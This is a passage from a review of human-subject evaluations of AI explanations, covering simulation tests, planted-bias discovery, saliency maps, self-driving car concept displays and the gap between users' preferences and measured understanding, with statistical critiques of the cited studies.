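A model can therefore be 20 points more accurate than people in every condition and still rank the conditions correctly. But people's accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between counterfactual and causal explanations, so a model that overestimates accuracy by 3 points more for causal explanations than for counterfactual ones will reverse their order. Across four of the studies they replicated, Kenny and colleagues found that models reproduced large human differences more often than small ones (ρ = 0.54).

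They give several other limits on using models in place of people:

- Models can be too good at a task for explanations to make a difference. This ceiling effect occurred when they had to identify people's professions from short biographies.
- Models may have seen a public dataset, or the results of a published study, during training.
- Some of the original study materials were no longer available, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.
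- Asking one model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, not how much people differ in expertise or attention.
- Companies can update the models they offer online, which may change the results.

More runs don't solve these problems. The models reproduced an average of 93% of the comparisons from their own full results with 100 runs, and 97% with 300 runs. These figures measure how stable a model's ranking is, not whether people would agree with it.

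Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement other evaluations and to choose which methods to test on people, not to replace user testing. Their teaching task used only numbers, not images, so even this use is unproven for the bird and butterfly experiments. A model that already recognises a viceroy butterfly is also a poor substitute for a novice. It can still help check the materials, for example by trying to answer the test questions without the lesson. If it can answer them from the class names alone, the names reveal too much.

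## Testing whether people have learned what the model does

In the bird experiments, participants scored a point whenever they named the right species, so they could get every question right without knowing how the classifier recognises the birds.

Suppose that Alpha birds have striped wings and Bravo birds have plain ones. In a collection of photographs, split equally between the two species, 95% of the Alphas are beside water and 95% of the Bravos are among trees. A classifier trained on these photographs labels a bird "Alpha" whenever the picture contains water. A heatmap that marks the water is faithful to this classifier, but someone who learns from it will misname every Alpha among trees. That person could learn to tell the species apart by studying a heatmap that marks the wings, even though the classifier doesn't use the wings.

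The table gives these two learners' scores on new photographs from the same collection and on a balanced set in which the classifier gets half the photographs wrong.

| What the person learned to look at | Naming the species, same collection | Predicting the classifier, same collection | Naming the species, balanced set | Predicting the classifier, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
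| Water | 95% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Both learners seem to understand both the birds and the classifier when tested on photographs from the same collection, but the balanced set shows that each has learned only one of the two.

### The task, the model and the model's errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that a person can understand:

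- The task boundary, *f*, gives the correct answer for each input. For the birds, it depends on the wings.
- The model boundary, *g*, gives the model's answer. Here it depends on the water.
- The model error, *z*, is 1 where *f* and *g* disagree and 0 elsewhere. Here it is 1 for Alphas in the trees and Bravos beside water.

They reviewed 32 papers with human studies and found that every behavioural measure of understanding concerned at least one of the three. Which of them matters most depends on the person. A doctor mainly needs the task boundary, while someone whose loan application a model has rejected may care more about the model boundary and the errors, which could be grounds for an appeal.

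Chen and colleagues then ask which of these an explanation can improve. Most methods compute an explanation from the model alone, so it contains no information about the correct answer beyond what the model already has. From this they derive two results:

- If people cannot see the model's output, an explanation can help them predict it.
- If people can see the output, an explanation cannot help them find the correct answer or the model's errors any better than the output alone does, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

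Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport. But it can't judge whether the association makes sense, so its best strategy is to copy the model.

An explanation can give a person reason to suspect that a model is mistaken in two ways. She may know that a feature the model used is irrelevant, as when a heatmap for a picture of a bird marks the water. She may also know that a feature points the other way, as when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because he is well educated. People don't need an explanation to find errors in tasks they already do perfectly, such as recognising everyday objects, because they can compare the model's answer with their own.

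The second result doesn't rule out teaching with explanations. It concerns a single case and a person whose understanding stays the same, whereas learners in a teaching experiment see many cases, often labeled with the correct species. A heatmap can draw their attention to the wings, and they can then check whether the wings distinguish the species.

Confidence scores also have to be checked against the correct answers, to confirm that low scores go with mistakes. After that, even a person who doesn't know what a husky is has reason to distrust a classifier that is only 51% sure. In the study by Labarta and colleagues, people judged a classifier's answers best when they saw confidence scores. Chen and colleagues recommend adding information about the model's accuracy to explanations, for example by reporting how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

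Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated model. People agreed with its answers more often when the experiment prevented them from using their knowledge of the task, and when the explanation matched what they already believed. This supports the general idea that people's knowledge determines how they use explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly confirm the two results.

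### Forms of the simulation test

In forward simulation, the basic simulation test, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after a change to the input. For example, they might see that the husky classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, then predict its label if grass replaced the snow. This is harder to predict from general knowledge of dogs, because the animal stays the same.

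In a bias-discovery test, researchers ask participants directly about the model, for example whether the background affects the classifier's answer. Researchers can score the replies only if they know what the model relies on, so they usually build the bias into the model themselves.

In the first two tests, people can do well without understanding the model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that an explanation written without access to the model can help people predict the model's answers if the explanation is right about the task and the model usually is too. The wing heatmap would help people in this way with photographs from the original collection. People can also predict familiar cases by comparing them with earlier ones, so the benchmark uses test questions that differ systematically from the explained ones.

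Language models can take simulation tests in place of people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations. When they do, a high score is not evidence that the explanations helped.

### Predictions before and after explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original forward test showed people an explanation of the same case they had to predict. This makes the test trivial with many explanation methods. LIME, for example, includes an estimate of the model's output in its explanation.

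Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids this. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and had them predict two kinds of classifier. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four phases:

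1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

Participants never saw an explanation of a test case and could not look back at the examples during the test. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation of the original input and predicted the output for an edited version. The researchers balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that knowing the true answer did not help participants predict the output. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise a method that explained only a few cases very clearly could have got a high score.

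The study compared five methods, including two existing ones, LIME and Anchor. Prototype is itself a classifier. It matches each input to the most similar stored example and shows that example. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output changes. Composite combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

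| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
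| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The first two columns group the answers by data, and the last two group the same answers by test. Only the two results in bold, LIME for census records (*p* = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032), are significant at the 5% level. Even if no explanation helped, 20 comparisons would produce one such result by chance on average, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Hase and Bansal describe the evidence for LIME and Prototype as clear, which seems too strong.

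The margins of error are also wide enough to hide useful effects. Most of the methods could have improved accuracy by 5 or even 10 points without the study detecting it.

Another weakness of the design is that everyone got explanations in the second half. By then, participants had seen the examples twice and the test cases once, so any improvement could come partly from practice. A group that repeated the procedure without explanations would have measured this. But practice should make explanations look better than they are, so it can't account for the lack of improvement in most of the table.

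### Finding a bias that the researchers planted

Sorting many images by the model's output is a simple way to look for a bias and requires no explanation method. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether two more elaborate kinds of explanation do better.

They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has the same pair moved outwards. When the legs were close to the middle, colour provided an extra clue, because Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

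A classifier doesn't necessarily use every clue in its training data, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the output changed. Moving the legs reversed the classification in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Changes to the legs and colour pushed the output in a consistent direction, but changes to the background didn't. The correct test answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape were relevant and that background and posture were not.

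In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy".
- The counterfactual display showed rows in which an animal gradually changed until the classifier gave the other answer.
- The concept display showed groups of images that activated the same internal feature of the classifier, with the responsible regions highlighted.

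Participants then said whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 192 people in the analysis.

| Display | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

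Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images overall (*p* = 0.44). They helped people notice the legs and the colour, but led more people to think that the background mattered. The cause was a flaw in the counterfactuals, which changed the background very slightly along with the relevant attributes. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 took it as evidence that the background was relevant.

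People did significantly worse with concepts than with the sorted images (*p* < 0.001), and worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The figures imply that 81% of people who saw the concepts called the background relevant, while only 32% called the colour relevant. The highlighting often covered the whole animal or part of the background, so it couldn't show whether colour, shape or posture was responsible.

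With every display, some people also assumed that a relevant attribute would always go with the same kind of animal. When they saw blue animals of both kinds, they concluded that colour didn't matter, and most of them missed the colour bias.

Counterfactuals may have done worse than the table suggests. The researchers excluded people whose written answers revealed a serious misunderstanding or were copied and pasted. This removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 who saw concepts, but only 9 of the 80 who saw sorted images. If the explanations caused some of the misunderstandings, excluding these people hid part of the harm.

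### Saliency maps designed to give the answer away

A method might fail a simulation test because its maps are poor, or because people can't use any map. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included an "oracle" map to separate these possibilities. Its highlighting followed simple rules, so most of the test images with the same answer had the same pattern.

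Their participants had experience with machine learning and did one of two tasks. In the first, they chose the better of two models for detecting buses and trains, both overall and for individual images. One of the models had learned from mislabelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the second, a counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Everyone studied 32 examples first. Some people saw no maps, some saw them only with the examples, and the rest saw them during the test too.

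| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was for people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout, who were 19 points worse at choosing the better model (*p* = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083).

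This is weak evidence that the maps are useless. Judging from the percentages, each group had only five to seven people, so the margin of error for a difference between groups is at least 12 points, even if each person's answers are independent. People who had the oracle map throughout scored 8 and 11 points higher than people without maps. Those could be real benefits that the study was too small to confirm.

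Im and colleagues also had participants describe the models in words and concluded that explanations led to more accurate descriptions, but this is true of only one task. When choosing between models, 42% of people with the oracle map mentioned that one model wrongly responded to cars, compared with 17% of people without maps and 13% of people with real ones. These are small numbers of people, probably five of 12, one of six and three of 24.

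The blurring task gave the opposite result. The main pattern was that blurring didn't change the model's answer if the model had found no bus or train in the original image. Of the people without maps, 83% described this pattern, compared with 33% of those with the oracle map and 13% of those with real maps. If six people had no maps and 24 had real maps, the gap between those two groups is unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.002). People who had maps during the test often read each map separately instead of comparing the image with earlier examples, which may be why they missed this simple pattern.

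### A comparison with random explanations

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a much larger study, with 796 crowd workers. Participants judged model error instead of predicting individual outputs. In each of ten trials, they saw bar charts of the features behind two models' estimates of an Airbnb listing's price, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse.

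Some people saw SHAP explanations. Others saw the weights of a ridge or lasso model, two simple linear models that need no separate explanation method. A control group saw random bars as a "placebo" explanation. The "sparse" version of the data had eight extra features, most of them categories that apply to only some listings.

| Bars shown | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
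|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

People in the control group, who had random bars, should have been right half the time, but they reached 60% on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they chose the model with the smaller error shown on screen, although they had been told not to rely on it. That strategy gives the right answer in five of the ten dense trials and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the group's scores.

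SHAP's 69.5% on sparse data is almost 20 points above guessing, but only 9 points above the control group, which saw random bars. Ridge was 13 points below the control group on the same data, so its explanations led to worse decisions than random ones. On dense data, no explanation beat random bars by more than 6 points. The number of features shown made no clear difference.

### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

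The most positive recent results come from *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works. The researchers modified a self-driving car's planner, the part that chooses its path. Their method, CW-Net, makes the planner score its situation on a list of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and then choose a path from those scores alone. The dashboard shows the scores as percentages. Because the planner's choice depends on the scores, they are faithful to its decision by design, even when they are wrong about the road.

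On a private track, a safety driver's first idea about the car's behaviour was wrong in three situations:

- The car kept stopping near a zone for picking up passengers, and the driver blamed the zone. The display suggested that the car was too close to parked vehicles. When the driver moved it farther away, it set off again.
- The car braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display suggested that the car had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still braked.
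- The car stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner was not receiving any data about cyclists, and an emergency system was doing the braking.

In the last case, MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the driver had assumed the car was detecting the cyclist. The driver had correctly predicted that the car would stop, but was wrong about why. After seeing the display, the driver approached the cyclist more slowly.

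The scores for the parked vehicles came from a different version of the system, in which the concepts ran alongside the planner but did not determine its decisions. The claim that the explanations are faithful by design therefore doesn't apply to that case, although the result of moving the car supported the explanation.

The researchers then showed videos of these events to nine experts and 30 people from the general public. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, first without the explanation and then with it. Eight of the experts and 27 of the others chose better reasons with the explanation, and those who did also tended to make better predictions. The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers just because they took the second video as a hint that they should.

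A third study did have a control group. Of the 99 people in the analysis, 51 saw driving videos with CW-Net's concepts and 48 saw the same videos with the car's speed and steering. The videos showed six surprising events, such as needless braking, and six ordinary ones. After each video, the screen went blank and participants answered six two-choice questions. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where a positive number favours the concepts.

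| What the questions asked | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What information the car was using | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it acted as it did | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do if something changed | 0.61 | −0.14 |

For surprising events, all three differences were significant. The last row reports a counterfactual simulation test, which gives the best evidence that people had learned to predict the car. Its effect of 0.61 (95% interval 0.20 to 1.01) means roughly 73% of the people with concepts did better than the average person without them. The larger effect for the first question is less informative, because the answer may have been almost explicit in the concepts on the screen.

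During ordinary events, people who saw the concepts were half a standard deviation worse at explaining why the car acted as it did. The difference had a *p* of about 0.01 before correction for the number of tests and was not significant afterwards. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm during these events, but harm remains quite possible.

The videos for this study came from public roads in Las Vegas. For safety, a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers selected moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. A replication should use videos of the planner driving, and more than two surprising events for each concept.

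The control group was also an easier baseline to beat than the sorted images in the study by Sixt and colleagues. Speed and steering reveal little about why a car brakes, whereas the sorted images let people compare many inputs with the model's outputs. Adding a group that watched extra videos of the car in similar situations would test whether the concepts are more useful than watching more of the car's behaviour.

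## Comparing preferences with measured understanding

Suppose people prefer saliency map A to saliency map B, but those who learn from B do better on the test. Researchers who ran only a preference survey would then choose a different map from those who ran only a teaching experiment. To find out whether such conflicts happen, researchers have to measure both what people prefer and how well they perform. Few studies have done so, and some of those collected ratings instead of comparisons or measured performance while the AI's help was still on the screen.

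### Satisfaction with empty explanations

Shymanski et al. ran a teaching experiment in which 189 people learned when to start claiming US Social Security benefits. Someone who claims later gets larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends on how long they live and whether they have a spouse. Participants chose ages in ten practice scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. One group saw nothing else. A second group also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase their monthly payments. A third group got an empty ("placebic") explanation, which in the same case was only that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then faced ten new scenarios without explanations.

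| Average error, in years | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had useful explanations came about half a year closer to the best age than people who had empty ones (*p* = 0.0025). They also did better than people who had no explanation, but that difference was significant only for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy (*p* = 0.036), not for the error (*p* = 0.073).

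The abstract's claim that people found the empty and useful explanations equally satisfying is true of only one of the survey's scores, "satisfaction with the agent", which came from statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". Another score, "explanatory power", came from statements about matters such as whether the explanations helped the participant understand the scenarios, and its result was inconclusive (*p* = 0.09). The published statistics imply that useful explanations scored about 0.4 points higher on this seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.0. Asking about understanding may therefore detect some of the difference that is missed by asking about enjoyment.

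Participants with lower test error tended to give higher ratings for explanatory power (*r* = −0.32) and for the practice section (*r* = −0.39). Shymanski et al. conclude that the ratings depended more on participants' performance than on the explanations. This is plausible because, unlike in the study by Lage and colleagues, participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer and filled in the survey afterwards.

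### Preferences for the less useful explanation

A preference can also reverse when the task changes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants predicted the AI's answer in one experiment and, in another, judged the meals themselves with the AI's recommendation on the screen.

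People predicting what the AI would do preferred and trusted the photographs, while those judging the meals preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they recognised the AI's mistakes better with the photographs. A survey could therefore have favoured either explanation, depending on its participants' task.

The second experiment measured team performance, so it doesn't show which explanation would teach people more. Each participant also saw few mistakes. The first experiment had six in 24 questions, three for each kind of explanation, and the second had a similar set-up.

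*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared which explanations people preferred with how well people predicted a model's behaviour. The 29 participants watched a software agent move through a grid of rooms, where it could explore or clear rubble to reach victims. The researchers' method, Path, fits a decision tree that imitates the agent, picks out the rules that apply to the current situation, and has a language model turn them into an explanation. Participants predicted the agent's next move before and after they saw an explanation. In a separate task, they compared pairs of explanations and said which better helped them understand the next move.

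| Path compared with | Predicting the next move | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| State: a language model that sees samples of the agent's behaviour instead of rules | Path better | No significant preference |
| Template: the rules in a fixed wording | Path better | Path |
| Explanations by a human expert | No significant difference | Human expert |

The odds of a correct prediction were 14 or 18 times as high with Path as with State, depending on whether the main text or the appendix matches the figures to the right comparisons. Yet the same people showed no clear preference between the two, even though they were asked specifically about helpfulness for the next move.

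In interviews, some participants said they knew that a State explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, arguing that it would have been valid for an agent with a different strategy. An expert checked 20 cases in which the agent was exploring but its move would also have suited an agent heading for rubble, and found that the State explanation named the wrong strategy in all of them. The language model had assumed that a rescue agent would go for the rubble. A person might well assume the same, so such explanations can sound reasonable.

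The comparison with the human expert is weaker evidence of a gap. Only 16 pairs of predictions differed between Path and the expert's explanations, and the reported *p* of 0.455 corresponds to a 10–6 split. Significance would have required a split of at least 13–3, so the human explanations could have been moderately better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements in explanations. Participants' marks had no significant relationship with the actual errors, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 10, so the study was too small to tell whether people were good or very bad at detecting them.

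### People who differ from the group

The average can hide conflicts within individuals. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), 17 people directed a virtual self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a saliency map or a decision tree. After the first task, 30% of the suggestions were faulty. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves and marked each faulty suggestion by giving an irrelevant reason for it, such as "We should turn left because it's near noon."

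As a group, participants ranked sentences first, saliency maps second and trees last. They also accepted faulty advice less often with sentences than with saliency maps (*p* < 0.01), so preference and performance agreed for these two formats. But 20% of participants preferred trees to saliency maps, and more than a quarter did at least as well with another format as with sentences. Several people performed worst with their favourite format.

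Each person used each format in only three of the main tasks, so a few careless answers could change which format looked best for that person. If preference and performance were unrelated, about a third of people, or five or six of the 17, would still do worst with their favourite format. The test also favours sentences, since an irrelevant reason is easier to notice in words than in a highlighted street scene.

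A later study of 30 people, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), found much the same for the group as a whole. People preferred language to the other two formats and performed better with it than with feature-importance maps. Those who favoured the maps did not do best with them, so letting each user choose a format may not help.

### Preferences that agree with performance

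Bayesian Teaching chooses example images by estimating which ones would lead a simulated learner to the AI's answer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* asked people which examples had influenced the AI more, not which ones they liked. They picked the helpful examples over deliberately misleading ones 64% of the time and over random ones 53% of the time, which is reliably but only slightly above chance (95% interval 51% to 55%).

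A separate group of 631 people predicted which label the AI would choose. The table compares those who saw no explanation with those who saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

| Correct predictions | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Compared with random examples, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of correctly predicting the AI's answer when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The preference for helpful examples is therefore consistent with the direction of their measured effect. People also preferred them more strongly for unfamiliar categories, where examples most improved predictions of the AI's correct answers.

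But the overall gain of 5 points in the table comes mainly from the saliency maps, which made people readier to believe that the AI had made a mistake, so it isn't evidence for the examples. The gain also depends on the AI being wrong in two thirds of the cases. Assuming people's accuracy rates for right and wrong AI answers stayed the same, the explanations would help only if the AI were wrong more than about 36% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would lower people's accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

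In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on Bayesian Teaching by choosing examples for a particular kind of learner. Their program estimates which features the learner already uses, then picks images where the explanation should most change the learner's mind about the model's answer. Fifty people studied 20 examples chosen by this method, and another 50 studied 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching. Both groups then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new images and rated their own understanding.

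For road signs, the new method improved predictions by 11.5% (*p* = 0.007) and raised ratings of understanding (*p* = 0.037). For birds, neither measure differed significantly overall. Predictions were 6 points better for the six bird photographs that the classifier got wrong, but this is within the margin of error, which is at least 8 points with 300 answers per group.

The two measures agree on both subjects, but the claim in the paper's introduction that participants preferred the new method is too strong, because no participant compared the two methods and the questions were about understanding. The difference on road signs may also have been unusually easy to notice. According to Rong and colleagues, the Bayesian Teaching examples reflected the important features of only two of the four classes in the test, so people could tell that they had not learned enough.

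If a preference survey and a test of understanding agree about one pair of methods, that is weak evidence that the survey can replace the test, because two unrelated measures would rank the pair the same way half the time. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a review of user studies whose results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent.

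### Possible causes of a gap

| Possible cause | How it could separate liking from learning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A smoothly written explanation feels informative even if it is empty | None of these studies varied fluency alone |
| Familiarity | People like a format or subject they already know | The Bayesian Teaching study measured familiarity with the image categories, not with the format |
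| Length | A long explanation seems thorough but takes effort to use | Experiments have varied length, but not to compare liking with learning |
| Agreement with prior belief | People approve of reasons they would have given themselves | The Bayesian Teaching study examined its effect on predictions, not on liking |
| Mental effort | People dislike explanations that make them think | Buçinca and colleagues asked how demanding each kind was, but did not vary effort alone |

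The evidence on length is mixed even for preferences. Ramon and colleagues found that people nearly always preferred six features to three. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied. People may like a longer explanation when they only have to judge it but find it tiresome when they have to use it.

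Prior belief is the best supported of the possible causes. Without explanations, participants in the Bayesian Teaching study mostly predicted that the AI would give the correct label, as if it classified images the way they did. They were worse at anticipating the AI's mistakes when the categories were more familiar. If people also judge explanations by whether they match their own reasoning, they will tend to prefer the map of the husky's muzzle to the map of the snow. The interviews by Zhang and colleagues also support this account, but a few remarks after an experiment don't establish the cause.

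A direct test would vary one cause and measure both preference and understanding. For example, researchers could write short and long versions of both the useful and the empty Social Security explanations. If the long versions got higher ratings but taught no more, length would account for part of the gap.

### The case for preference surveys

Participants in a teaching experiment read the explanations because the researchers pay them to. Other people can ignore an explanation they dislike, and then they learn nothing from it. Suppose explanation A raises readers' accuracy by 5 points and 70% of users read it, while B raises it by 8 points but only 30% read it. The average gain across all users is 3.5 points for A and 2.4 for B, so A helps more overall even though its readers learn less.

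Buçinca and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they say preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations. But none of these studies checked whether people are more likely to read the explanations they prefer when reading is optional. Researchers could measure that by putting each explanation behind a button and recording clicks and reading time.

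Surveys are also cheap. In the Bayesian Teaching study, participants earned $1.00 for comparing examples, which took about 5 minutes, and $2.50 for the prediction task, which took about 15 minutes. Given the number of people recruited, payments came to $40 for each version of the comparison and about $110 for each version of the prediction task. A team with 20 candidate explanations could use a survey to shorten the list before testing the remaining ones on learners.

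Such a survey would have correctly ruled out Zhang and colleagues' Template explanations, and probably the misleading examples. But it might not have ruled out the empty Social Security explanations, and it could have ruled out the meal photographs that helped people notice the AI's mistakes. Dropping only the explanations that lose heavily is therefore safer, as is checking why they lost. Explanations that people can't read are poor candidates, but any that people merely find demanding may deserve a test.

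### Running both tests on the same explanations

A combined study can compare explanations A and B in six steps:

1. Produce both explanations for the same model and the same randomly drawn cases.
2. Write down the smallest differences that would matter, such as a 60% share of the preferences and 5 points of test accuracy.
3. Assign people at random to four groups. Three groups learn the task, one with A, one with B and one with an empty explanation of similar length. The fourth group only takes the survey.
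4. Test the learners on new cases without explanations, and keep their scores from them for now.
5. Ask the learners to rate the explanation they used. Then show them and the survey group pairs of A and B, and ask which is better for learning the task, with one undecided answer.
6. Tell the learners their scores.

This order keeps learners from basing their rating of an explanation on a score they have just seen. The group with empty explanations shows whether people give lower ratings when content is missing. The survey group's answers show what people think of A and B before using either, and the learners' answers show whether using an explanation changes that opinion. Learners may favour the explanation they already know, so the A and B groups should be the same size. Asking for reasons adds little, because people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had not made.

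If the claim is about understanding the model, step 4 should use a simulation test instead of the classification test. With either test, the results for A fall into one of four combinations.

| | A's learners score higher than B's | A's learners do not score higher |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | Choose A | Do not cite A's popularity as evidence of understanding |
| People do not prefer A | Improve A's presentation and test it again | Drop A |

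If people prefer explanation A to explanation B but learners do equally well with either, A is still a sensible choice, because people may be more willing to read it. If learners do better with B, the researchers could try to present B's content in A's style.

When people learn more from A but don't prefer it, the researchers should find out what they dislike about it. Shorter sentences or a clearer layout might help, but the researchers should test the new version too, since the feature people dislike could be the one that makes them think.

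Researchers should put a result in the right-hand column only if the study was large enough to rule out a useful benefit. Many simulation tests with null results were too small to do this. Suppose 62% of 200 people in the survey group prefer A, and A's learners score 80% while B's score 78%. With 87 learners in each group, ten test questions per learner and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 7 points. The preference is clear, but A could teach worse than B, equally well, or better by more than the 5 points that matter. If A and B teach equally well, the researchers would need about 160 learners in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point benefit.
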